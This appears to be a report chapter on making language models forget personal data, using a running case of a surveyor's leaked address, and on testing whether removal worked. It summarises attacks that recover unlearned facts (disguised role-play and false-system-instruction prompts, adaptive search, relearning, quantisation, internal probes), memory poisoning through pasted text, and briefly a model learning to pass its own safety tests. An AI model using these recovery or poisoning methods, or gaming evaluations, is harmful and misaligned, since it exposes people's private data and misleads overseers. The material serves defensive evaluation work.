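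Some pages will get past the filter, but the developer can try to limit how much the model learns from each of them by removing repeated text, which is called deduplication. Repetition has a strong effect. In small-scale tests in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), an ordinary model learned to predict repeated passages almost perfectly. Software can find exact copies by comparing a code computed from each passage, and near-copies by counting the phrases they share.

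Deduplication would not merge 300 differently worded articles about the fraud claim, and training on the same collection several times repeats even the unique pages. The developer should record every source when it merges copies. Otherwise, it may delete the address from one page and let another copy of that page replace it in the next run.

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on the influence of each record. A common method is to cap each record's contribution to a training step and then add random noise. The guarantee has the same form as the ε and δ definition of approximate unlearning, but it compares training with and without one record. It weakens if Ana's address is on several pages. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, including 30 such pages could make an outcome up to e³ (about 20) times as likely.

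This makes memorization less likely but doesn't delete anything. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that each record may still have a small influence on the model, whereas deletion requires that it have none. Setting ε to zero would remove that influence, but the model would then learn nothing from its data. Xu and colleagues add that the guarantee applies to training and doesn't fulfill a later deletion request. After Ana complains, the company still has to delete her page and decide what to do about the weights.

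### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering removes a topic for every user, including those who need it for legitimate work. Some researchers therefore train one model so that the chosen knowledge collects in a part they can switch off. Their method, gradient routing, controls which weights each text can change during training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) credits the method to Cloud and colleagues and describes three steps: expand the network, route the training updates, and remove the added part.

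Shilov and colleagues tested a version called selective gradient masking on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights. The researchers switched the reserved part off for some of the other articles, so the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

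This can work even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same topic mostly changes that part too, an effect the researchers call absorption. They measured it in a smaller model with Spanish as the topic to remove. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but the remaining network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens.

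*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that gives each topic its own small module alongside a large shared network. For five different combinations of topics, GRAM came close to the results of separate filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. When half of the labels were missing, it removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. Its performance on the removed topics matched that of an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. In a test on children's stories, a design with separate modules but no large shared network performed only as well on general text as an ordinary model after a quarter of its training.

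These methods require the developer to choose the topics before training, so they can't handle a later request like Ana's. Ghosal and colleagues come closer to handling one by making every document removable. In their design, called NULLs, each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each Wikipedia article uses the shared neurons and its own random selection of 100 from the pool. Facts found in only one article tend to collect in that article's neurons, while facts repeated across articles collect in the shared ones. Switching off an article's neurons had nearly the same effect on its facts as retraining without the article. By contrast, NPO and gradient ascent damaged related facts about as quickly as the target facts.

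NULLs still has two weaknesses for a request like Ana's. First, if several pages give her address, the shared neurons may learn it, and switching off one page's neurons won't remove it. Second, if the company only stops using a page's neurons, someone with the weights can turn them on again. Setting those neurons to zero would make the removal permanent, but other pages use them too. If each page has 100 neurons chosen at random from 8,000, one permanent deletion removes an average of 1.25% of another page's neurons, and 100 deletions remove about 72%, so permanent deletion may work only for a small number of requests.

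| Study | Largest model (weights) | Material removed | Resistance to relearning | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filtering | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Substantial through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | No loss found outside biology |
| Rathi and Radford, token filtering | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as RMU | Slight loss in biology |
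| Shilov and colleagues, gradient masking | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens, against 13 million for RMU and 85 to 92 million for filtering | Equivalent to losing about 5% of training computation |
| Roland and colleagues, GRAM | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code | Similar to filtering after training on about half a million tokens | Close to an ordinary model |
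| Ghosal and colleagues, NULLs | 1 billion | Wikipedia articles; the Harry Potter books | Resisted an attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in under 10 steps | Matched an ordinary model |

All of these models are small by current standards. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, published in October 2026, extends the approach to models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning. But its method adds removable modules to a finished model to confine what the model learns next, so it doesn't help with knowledge the model already has.

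Moving knowledge that a model has already learned is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), also from October, tries to move hazardous knowledge from a finished model into removable experts, parts of the network that handle only some of the tokens. After the researchers removed these experts, the model still answered 64.3% of the WMDP questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and needed a further clean-up step. Separating knowledge during pretraining can also fail. *Pristine Models* (2026), which gives unsafe concepts in an image generator their own detachable branch, reports poor isolation unless the training explicitly controls what goes into the branch.

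### Ana's data and the next model

The current assistant has no removable part that holds Ana's address, and retraining it for her alone would be hard to justify while the output filter works. The company should instead add her request to a permanent exclusion list for future training. Before the next run, it should redact the address from every page that states or implies it, and search any text written by the old model for it. It should apply the list again whenever it collects new data, because another website may have copied the address.

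Retraining is less reliable for correcting the fraud claim. If the error came from associating Ana's name with the other surveyor's trial, a new model could make the same mistake after training on accurate articles. The company should add a clear statement of her record to the training data.

The old weights still contain the address after the new model replaces them. The company should delete the old weights and all saved copies once it no longer needs them, unless a legal hold applies.

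## Testing whether the fact is gone

Suppose that after the further training, the model declines to say where Ana lives. One refusal is weak evidence, so the company needs an acceptance test, a fixed series of checks that the changed model must pass before it replaces the old one. First, the engineers confirm that the original model could produce the address. They then ask the changed model for it, both directly and in reworded questions, check for damage to related facts and general ability, and finally try to recover the address. They run these checks with the output filter and every external store switched off, and test the complete assistant separately.

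### Three models side by side

If the changed model names Ana's street in 3% of its answers, it may still retain the address or it may be guessing. The engineers therefore ask three models each question: the original, the changed model, and a control that never learned the address. A retrained reference model would be the best control, but the company doesn't have one. An older model can stand in if a search of its training data doesn't find the address, although it may guess differently from a newer one.

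The engineers can also test the removal method on an invented fact. They teach one copy of the original model the address of an invented surveyor, then unlearn it with the same method and settings they used for Ana. They compare that copy with a control, a second copy that never saw the invented address. This test doesn't show whether Ana's own address is gone. Xu and colleagues note that the ease of removing a fact depends partly on when in training the model learned it, so a fact taught last week may be easier or harder to remove than an old one.

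They also advise setting the pass marks and the number of attempts before the test begins. Otherwise, an engineer who finds two leaks in 300 answers may be tempted to decide that two are acceptable.

### Direct questions and how to score them

How much a score of zero means after training depends on how often the original model gave the address. If the original gives it in 40 of 100 answers and the changed model gives it in none, something has clearly changed. If the original gives it in only 1% of answers, there is a 37% chance that it would not appear in 100 answers even if the training had no effect.

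The result also depends on the form of the question. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of 23 models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. According to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of them scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. For this kind of test, the engineers can reuse the ranking among invented addresses that they used to decide when to stop training.

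Somebody also has to read the answers, because a search for the exact address would miss "the old schoolhouse", and a low leak count can come from a broken model. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, reports that researchers at Hefei University of Technology asked an unlearned model where a person lived. The model repeated a single word over and over, and gave the same word when asked about the hair colour of someone in a photograph. Such a model discloses nothing and would score very well on forgetting, so the researchers score coherence separately.

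### Damage close to the fact

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) extends the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge with 100 safe biology questions and 100 safe cybersecurity questions, all close in subject to the hazardous ones. After RMU had removed hazardous biology knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B, its general knowledge score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, but its accuracy on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%.

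They also tried several ways of getting the hazardous answers back and recorded the most successful. The table shows the share of biology questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

| Model | Hazardous questions, asked directly (%) | Hazardous questions, best attack (%) | General knowledge (%) | Safe neighbouring questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | not reported | 60.1 | 100 |
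| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26.0 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29.0 |

RMU and SimNPO score about the same on direct questions, but RMU resists attack better, by 32 points. However, the RMU model does so badly on the safe biology questions in the last column that it may have lost knowledge of biology in general. The neighbouring questions also have a weakness, because GPT-5.2 wrote them and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set.

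Fixed lists of questions can miss such damage. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and Fleming, 2025) reports that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers in up to 98.7% of the test cases, all of which the original model could answer. That figure is a maximum from probes meant to expose damage, so it shouldn't be read as a typical failure rate. For Ana, the engineers should use the nearby questions they kept out of training and add new ones about her profession, her village and other surveyors.

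### The Microsoft study of adversarial questions

A person who wants the address may disguise the request, for example as part of a role-play. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) measured how often such requests work. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, on the invented authors in TOFU and then applied six unlearning methods. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the weights, while in-context unlearning adds examples to the input and SPUL adds a set of trained vectors to it.

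The team first computed forget quality, TOFU's measure of similarity to a retrained model. With two authors to forget, in-context unlearning scored 0.405 and SPUL 0.266. With 20 authors, both methods scored below 0.01, so the team left them out of the recovery tests.

For the remaining four methods, a second language model wrote and revised disguised versions of the 40 questions about the two authors. It used eight styles, or "suites", including role-play, claims of authority, false system instructions, multiple choice and text to complete. A third model compared each answer with the correct one and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

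| Method | Forget quality | Average recovery (%) | Least successful suite (%) | Most successful suite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5 | not reported | not reported |

SimNPO had nearly perfect forget quality but reduced recovery by only about 13 points. Microsoft's summary of 30 November, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Hughes, 2026), describes this as a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery.

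Disguising the request explains only part of the gap. One suite used almost plain requests for the fact and still recovered it in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. The two measures also differ, because forget quality compares the probabilities a model gives to prepared answers, while the recovery rate depends on what the model writes and how another model judges it.

One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the judge's scores and disagreed with the judge on three. In one case, the model revealed the correct fact, but the judge scored the answer 0.190, just below the threshold. In another, the model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored the answer 0.739. A higher threshold wouldn't reliably fix this. The wrong answer shares 11 of the correct answer's 14 words because both follow the same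 sentence pattern. Since a wrong answer can overlap this much with the correct one, the strong correlation between the judge's scores and word overlap (0.924) is weak evidence that the judge detects true disclosures.

The study's most serious gap is that it doesn't report how a control model never trained on the facts would answer the adversarial questions. Its main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his surname. Other answers are much harder to explain as guesses. One model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. The study therefore shows that forgotten facts can come back, but 72.8% to 84.3% is probably too high an estimate of how often the models remembered them.

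The team also translated the plain questions into seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. This test identified leaks by word overlap instead of using the judge. Overlap can miss a correct answer written in another script, which may explain why the rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were all zero.

### Repeated answers and a search that adapts

A fact that is absent from one answer may appear in the next. If each answer leaks Ana's address with probability 1%, independently of the others, the probability of at least one leak in 100 answers is

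1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, measured this on models with a billion weights that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors. They compared taking one answer per question, taking repeated answers, and running an adaptive search of up to 4,220 versions of each question that built on the most promising ones. The table gives the percentage of the 400 facts that each method recovered.

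| Method | One answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 8.25 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 3.75 | 8.75 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 7.25 | 14.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 18.50 | 34.50 | 45.25 | 60.00 |

For SimNPO, ten answers exposed 18.5% of the facts and 100 answers exposed 34.5%. If all the facts leaked at the same rate, 100 answers would have exposed about 87%, so some facts evidently leak often and others hardly at all. An average over many people is therefore a poor estimate of how often Ana's address leaks, and the engineers have to measure that rate separately.

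RMU resisted the adaptive search better than most methods here, yet it had the highest recovery rate in the Microsoft study, whose attacks followed REBEL's design. The studies used different models, settings and scoring. Rybak and colleagues' judge treated answers scoring around 0.8 as not leaked, while Gupta and colleagues counted every answer above 0.2 as leaked, so a recovery rate is hard to interpret without its threshold.

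A run without any leaks also leaves room for doubt. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no leak in 300 independent answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

The leak rate could therefore still be almost 1%, and at that rate 100 more answers would probably include a leak. If no answers leak the fact, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers. The limit applies only to the questions and settings the engineers used.

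### Relearning

A relearning test checks whether a little further training brings a removed fact back. Training the model on Ana's address wouldn't show that it had kept the address, because any model could learn it that way. A better design splits the removed facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing the first doesn't help with the second. After unlearning both, testers train the model on the first group and then ask about the second. If the model improves more than a control given the same training, this suggests that its weights still held the answers. 新智元 reports that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used this design in 2024 and restored accuracy to 88% of its level before unlearning.

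Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, which many different texts share. Ordinary unlearning shifts the activations mainly along these dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that shift. Their simplified mathematical model gives the share recovered along one direction as roughly

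1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 3% along the second.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before it computes the forget loss, so that the change goes into the minor ones. It works best with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on the second group of facts before and after relearning, for Llama 3.1 8B. The basic method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original directions.

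| Topic | Original model (%) | MLP Breaking (%) | With CIR (%) | With CIR and MCU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Dates of historical events | 68.4 | 27.0 → 51.5 | 32.7 → 39.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

This is a large improvement, and general knowledge scores stayed within about two points of the original. But much of the improvement comes from CIR. When the researchers added MCU to RMU without CIR, accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%. They focused mainly on relearning and left disguised questions and quantisation to later work.

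Resistance to one kind of recovery doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In Rybak and colleagues' tests on hazardous biology, NPO and SimNPO models relearned at similar speeds, but the adaptive search succeeded on 60% of questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU, the search succeeded more often for SimNPO than for NPO.

The engineers can't split a single address into a training set and a test set. If the company handles 50 people's requests in one batch, they can train a test copy of the model on 40 of the addresses and ask it about the other ten, including Ana's. They should give the control the same training, because learning 40 local addresses would help any model guess another. The test copy then contains private addresses again, so the company must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

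### Reduced precision and internal probes

Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so rounding can erase a small change. If the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both versions round to 0.3. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes a 2024 experiment in which 4-bit quantisation brought back a substantial part of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The engineers should therefore test every compressed version the company serves, and compress the control the same way.

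Someone with access to the weights can also look for the fact inside the model. In the Anthropic study that 新智元 describes, each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, the researchers reset a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed answers ranked first again. Resetting neurons restores part of the original model, but so few neurons could hardly contain many answers by themselves.

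The study found that unlearning hid the answers in two main ways. With some methods, reading cybersecurity text disrupted the model's later computation. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and the model suppressed it shortly before the output. The researchers also found that cybersecurity questions shifted the unlearned models' internal state in one common direction. Removing that direction from models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT raised the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

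Ordinary users of a hosted assistant can't do any of this, so the most important tests for them are the disguised questions and repeated answers. Internal probes matter more if the company plans to release the weights or fears that somebody will steal them.

### False alarms

A recovery test can supply the answer it is testing for. Diamant and colleagues abandoned one automated attack because the questions it generated often contained clues or partial answers. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues show that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. The model may therefore relearn the fact during the test and be wrongly judged never to have forgotten it. They also found that results vary considerably between tasks.

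An adaptive search is especially prone to this. In REBEL, the model that writes the questions is given the hidden answer and receives a higher score as the target model gets closer to it. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, because a model guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. On hazardous biology, REBEL reached 93% against one unlearning method and 31% against another. Without a control, it is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from knowledge and how much from how easily a question can sway the model's choice.

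The engineers can check for this by running the same search towards a false address. If the changed model produces an invented house number as readily as Ana's real one, the search is steering the model rather than recovering a stored fact. They should also run the search for the real address on the control. Xu and colleagues cite research in which related attacks, using trained input vectors, needed such controls to avoid false positives.

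A test that finds nothing should itself be checked to show that it can detect hidden knowledge. In one such check, described in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, researchers trained pairs of names and birthdays into one set of layers, then tried to unlearn them by changing only other layers. The layers holding the birthdays were unchanged, so the relearning test should have recovered information, and it did. The engineers could hide an invented address in a test copy in the same way and confirm that their tests find it.

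The control also shows the right result, which may not be zero. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal matches the retrained reference model only if that model would refuse too. If the reference model would guess Ana's street in 10% of its answers, a model that never names the street differs from it by at least 10 percentage points. Ana may be happy with that, but the company couldn't claim exact unlearning.

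### Six kinds of evidence

Xu and colleagues sort the evidence that a fact has been removed into six kinds and recommend reporting them separately, because a removal can fail in ways that a single score doesn't show.

| Kind of evidence | What it covers | Check for Ana's address |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How much of the fact's influence remains | Direct and reworded questions; rank among invented addresses |
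| Specificity | Changes to things outside the request | Her profession, her neighbours, other surveyors |
| Utility | Abilities the model must keep | General knowledge, coherent writing, refusal of dangerous requests |
| Robustness | Resistance to recovery | Disguised questions, repeated answers, relearning, quantisation, probes |
| Persistence | Whether the removal lasts | The same tests after later updates |
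| Completeness | Whether the tests reach every place and route | Weights, index, memories, caches and outside copies |

In their review of published studies, efficacy and utility tests were common, while tests of persistence and completeness were much less developed.

For completeness, they propose two scores based on a list of paths, the routes by which the fact could reach a user. Each path p has a weight w, which can reflect its risk. Let z be 1 if the engineers have finished testing the path and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the path passed and 0 otherwise. Then

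test coverage = Σ w·z / Σ w, and pass coverage = Σ w·z·b / Σ w.

Suppose Ana's address can be reached by five paths, which count equally: the model's weights, the document index, saved memories, the cache and the planning authority's website. The engineers test the first four, and only the cache fails, because it still returns an old answer. Test coverage is 80% (4/5) and pass coverage is 60% (3/5).

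These scores depend on how the engineers list the paths. If they split the index into documents, passages and embeddings, the total rises to seven paths. If all three pass, test coverage rises to 6/7 (86%) and pass coverage to 5/7 (71%), although the system is the same. A pass coverage of 60% also doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that the address is gone. A high score can't offset a failure, because under Xu and colleagues' rule every required path has to pass.

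### The limits of a pass

Diamant and colleagues argue that no method should be able to recover something a model has truly unlearned. With good controls, a recovery is strong evidence that the removal failed. But no number of failed attempts can show that every other method would fail too. The questions a person or model could ask are practically unlimited, and an attacker can design a new one after seeing the defence. For example, *Red teaming LLM unlearning* describes two ways to recover forgotten knowledge after unlearning with LUNAR, a method that had looked robust on standard tests.

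The definition of exact unlearning also concerns a distribution of models, while the company tests only one model, on a limited set of questions. A guarantee would need a proof about the procedure whose assumptions hold for the model in use. None of the training methods the company has tried for Ana's address has such a proof.

The company should reject the model if any version it serves gives the address more often than the control does, by more than chance would explain, or if its answers to the nearby questions have worsened by more than the agreed limit. If the model passes, the company should give Ana the details along with the result: "In 300 answers to each of 20 questions, the model did not give your address. Our attempts to recover it worked no better than they did on a model that never learned it. We can't rule out that another method would succeed, so we are leaving the output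 filter on."

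## Monitoring and debugging after the change

The changed model passed its acceptance test, and the company has put it into the assistant. Since the test, users have pasted emails into chats, the crawler has added pages to the index, and the company has begun preparing the next model update. Any of these could bring back Ana's address or the fraud claim, so the engineers need a way to notice if either returns and find the cause.

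### What an operator can see

| Question | External store | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system hold about Ana? | Search for her name and read the entries | Ask many questions and compare probabilities |
| When did that change? | Write log, with the time and source of each entry | Put the same questions to each saved version |
| What exactly changed? | A list of added and deleted words | Up to billions of small numerical differences |
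| What did this answer draw on? | Retrieval trace, the list of records in the model's input | Estimates from attribution or interpretability tools |
| How can the company undo it? | Restore or delete one entry | Return to an earlier version of the whole model |

Xu and colleagues warn that a history detailed enough to trace a fact can also preserve it. For example, the planning document's version history still shows Ana's deleted address. The company should keep the times and identifiers in these records but remove the text.

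The engineers monitor the weights mainly by checking what the assistant says. The output filter is a useful alarm, because each time it blocks Ana's address, some part of the assistant has just produced it. The engineers can also test a copy without the filter every day. At 300 answers a day, they need 100 days without a leak to rule out a leak rate above about one in 10,000 for those questions. They have to restart the count after any update to the weights.

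An overall measure of how far the model has moved is a poor substitute. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one question is

Σ p_old(y) · log [p_old(y) / p_new(y)],

summed over the possible answers y. Suppose the engineers average it over 10,000 questions, one of which asks where Ana lives. An update raises the probability of her address from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else. If all other answers to that question count as one, its divergence is about 2.2, but the average is only 0.0002. An alarm based on the average would probably ignore the return of her address.

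Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, might eventually allow more direct checks. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) gives the example of a model in which researchers have found 50 internal features that produce refusals. Checking those features after every update could be quicker than trying thousands of prompts. According to the post, mature tools for following features through training did not exist at the time.

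By the end of the year, such tools were in use but still limited. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic was building production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence, and had found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely. Such a tool might show that the model is processing Ana's address just before it declines a question. If the tool finds nothing, the address could still be in the weights.

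### One wrong answer, traced twice

Suppose four months after the change, a user reports that the assistant called Ana a convicted fraudster. An engineer opens the retrieval trace for that answer.

In the first version of the story, the trace lists a saved memory that reads "Avoid A. Rovik, fraud conviction". According to the write log, the assistant saved it three weeks earlier, when the user pasted in an email from one of Ana's competitors. The engineer repeats the question with that memory removed and everything else unchanged, and the claim disappears. She deletes the memory and any summary made from it, then searches the other stores for the email's wording.

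In the second case, the trace lists nothing about a conviction. The engineer switches off every store and asks the question 200 times. The claim appears in 12 answers, so the weights can produce it. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that keep facts in a database, combines the same two checks. There is no stored entry to inspect, but the company has saved 64 versions of the model since the change. If every version after the first bad one also produces the claim, the engineer can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the first bad one, and repeat, finding it in at most six rounds.

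The training record for that version lists conversation logs from before the correction, and several hundred of them contain the old answer about Ana, so they are the most likely cause. To confirm this, the engineers would have to repeat that update without the logs and see whether the claim still appears. If it doesn't, they can either repeat the later updates on top of the retrained version or return to the last good version and lose everything the model has learned since.

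### The safety argument for readable learning

Ana's company updates its model in separate releases. Under continual learning, a model would keep changing its weights while people use it, and the Oxford post argues that this would make safety test results go out of date. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons. If the training rewards satisfied users, the model gradually refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change its rules. The evaluators' report then no longer describes how the model behaves.

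The post contrasts this with retrieval, where an operator who finds a harmful document can delete it. Nobody can yet reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The post proposes logging what the model learns, retesting automatically when the model moves too far from its tested state, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold safety behaviour. Constant testing is not a complete solution, because the model might learn from the tests how to pass them.

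*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a LessWrong series, argues that the most concerning updates are those that people can't read and that can move the model arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested. If the agent's memories are text, a monitor can check what the agent kept, and the operator can delete them to return to the tested model. The post treats these properties as matters of degree, since researchers may be able to interpret some weight updates.

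It also gives reasons for caution. Text files are easy to copy, so an agent with bad goals could pass them to other agents without stealing any weights. A memory built up over months is hard to reproduce in a test before release. Some of the most difficult research may require changing the weights, which would give developers an incentive to give up learning in readable text.

The case for readable stores is strong for facts about a person, because an assistant gains little by learning Ana's record through its weights when a dated entry can supply the same information. It is weaker for skills, which are harder to write down. Even for facts, though, readable stores have problems.

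### Poisoned entries

The competitor's email is a simple case of memory poisoning, in which somebody plants text so that an assistant will save it and use it later. FORGETMENOT, the audit of five commercial assistants by Jarin and colleagues, provides some evidence of how easily this could happen. When invented users pasted in text containing cues such as "remember", Claude stored half of the identifiers (names and phone numbers, for example), compared with none from ordinary chats. Gemini stored all of the details about sensitive events, also compared with none.

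The test shows that pasted text can trigger storage. But the pasted details were true and about the users themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often an assistant would save a false claim about somebody else.

Weights can be poisoned too. The LessWrong post points out that an attacker could feed bad examples to a continually learning model one at a time, which is harder to detect than a batch submitted for training. A store at least lets the engineer find the planted entry and its source. The company can reduce the risk by having the assistant ask before it saves an instruction from pasted text, and by requiring review for any claim about a crime.

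### Stores too large to read

An engineer who reads each memory entry separately may miss what the entries disclose together. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in several memory systems. Deleting the message that disclosed a fact made the assistant reveal it in its answers 12 to 50 percentage points less often, but the remaining memories were enough to recover it in 85% to 99% of cases. Only 1.8% of the indirect evidence came from the same conversation as the disclosure, so an engineer who reviewed only that conversation would have missed nearly all of it.

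A stronger procedure deleted ten entries for each fact, enough to remove all the evidence the researchers had labelled if the software chose the right entries. Recovery still remained at 48% to 86%. In one system that stored only original messages and no summaries, recovery was 59% to 62%.

Ana's address is harder to infer than a preference or a habit, but several remarks about her garden, her street and her neighbours could together identify the house. The engineers should search for such combinations as well as for the address, perhaps with a language model that reads all the entries about her together. Most stores are too large for anyone to read in full, but software can search readable text and a person can check the result.

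### Entries that users cannot see

An operator may be able to read a store that its users can't. FORGETMENOT measured this gap in June and July 2026. Jarin and colleagues created two invented users with 83 personal details each, choosing rare values to make correct guesses less likely. The users mentioned the details in conversation, and the researchers then asked the assistants for each one directly. They also used indirect prompts, such as a task that required the detail or an urgent request to complete a sentence.

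They repeated this with all memory on, with the chat history deleted but saved memories kept, and with everything deleted. They waited 48 hours before the last round in case deletion took time. Two language models were used to judge the replies, and the better one matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500.

The table covers users who mentioned their details in ordinary chats. The first two columns of figures give the share of details that appeared at least once when saved memories were kept. The last two give the share of replies to direct questions that disclosed the detail.

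| Assistant | Details visible on the memory page (%) | Details revealed by direct questions (%) | Replies with a leak, saved memories kept (%) | Replies with a leak, everything deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 71.1 | 35.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini | 0 | 30.1 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 25.3 | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 48.2 | about 26 | 13.4 |

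The paper's headline figure, that users see about 20% less than the assistants store, is a difference in percentage points. On average, direct questions revealed 41.9% of the details and the memory pages showed 20.7%, a gap of 21.2 points, so users could see only about half of what the questions revealed. The gap varied greatly between assistants. Claude had none, while Gemini and Copilot showed users no details at all.

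All five assistants leaked something after full deletion. Gemini leaked nothing when asked direct questions after ordinary chats, but it leaked in 2.9% of its replies to indirect prompts and in 7.9% of its replies to direct questions when users had pasted in text with memory cues. The details the five assistants leaked included mental health problems, sexual orientation and self-harm.

Oddly, deletion barely changed Copilot's leak rate after ordinary chats, but lowered it from 33.3% to 1.9% after pasted text. Perhaps the deletion failed or was slow in one case, though two users are too few to tell. The main results also lack a control account that had never received the details, so some of the leaks may be guesses. A model could guess somebody's relationship status much more easily than a rare illness.

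The audit also shows why a monitor should vary its questions. In one example, when asked directly, Copilot said it had not stored the user's birth date, but it then gave the date in response to an indirect prompt.

### Entries and how the model uses them

A retrieval trace lists what the model received, but the model may not have based its answer on that material. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors, first alone and then as part of an agent with a memory and a search tool. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

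One method combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. It reduced Qwen3-8B's score on the forgotten authors from 43.6 to 16.8, the lowest of the three methods tested. When the same edited model ran inside the complete agent, it scored 36.9, the highest of the three. Search can't explain the increase, because the agent used it for only 0.5% of those questions.

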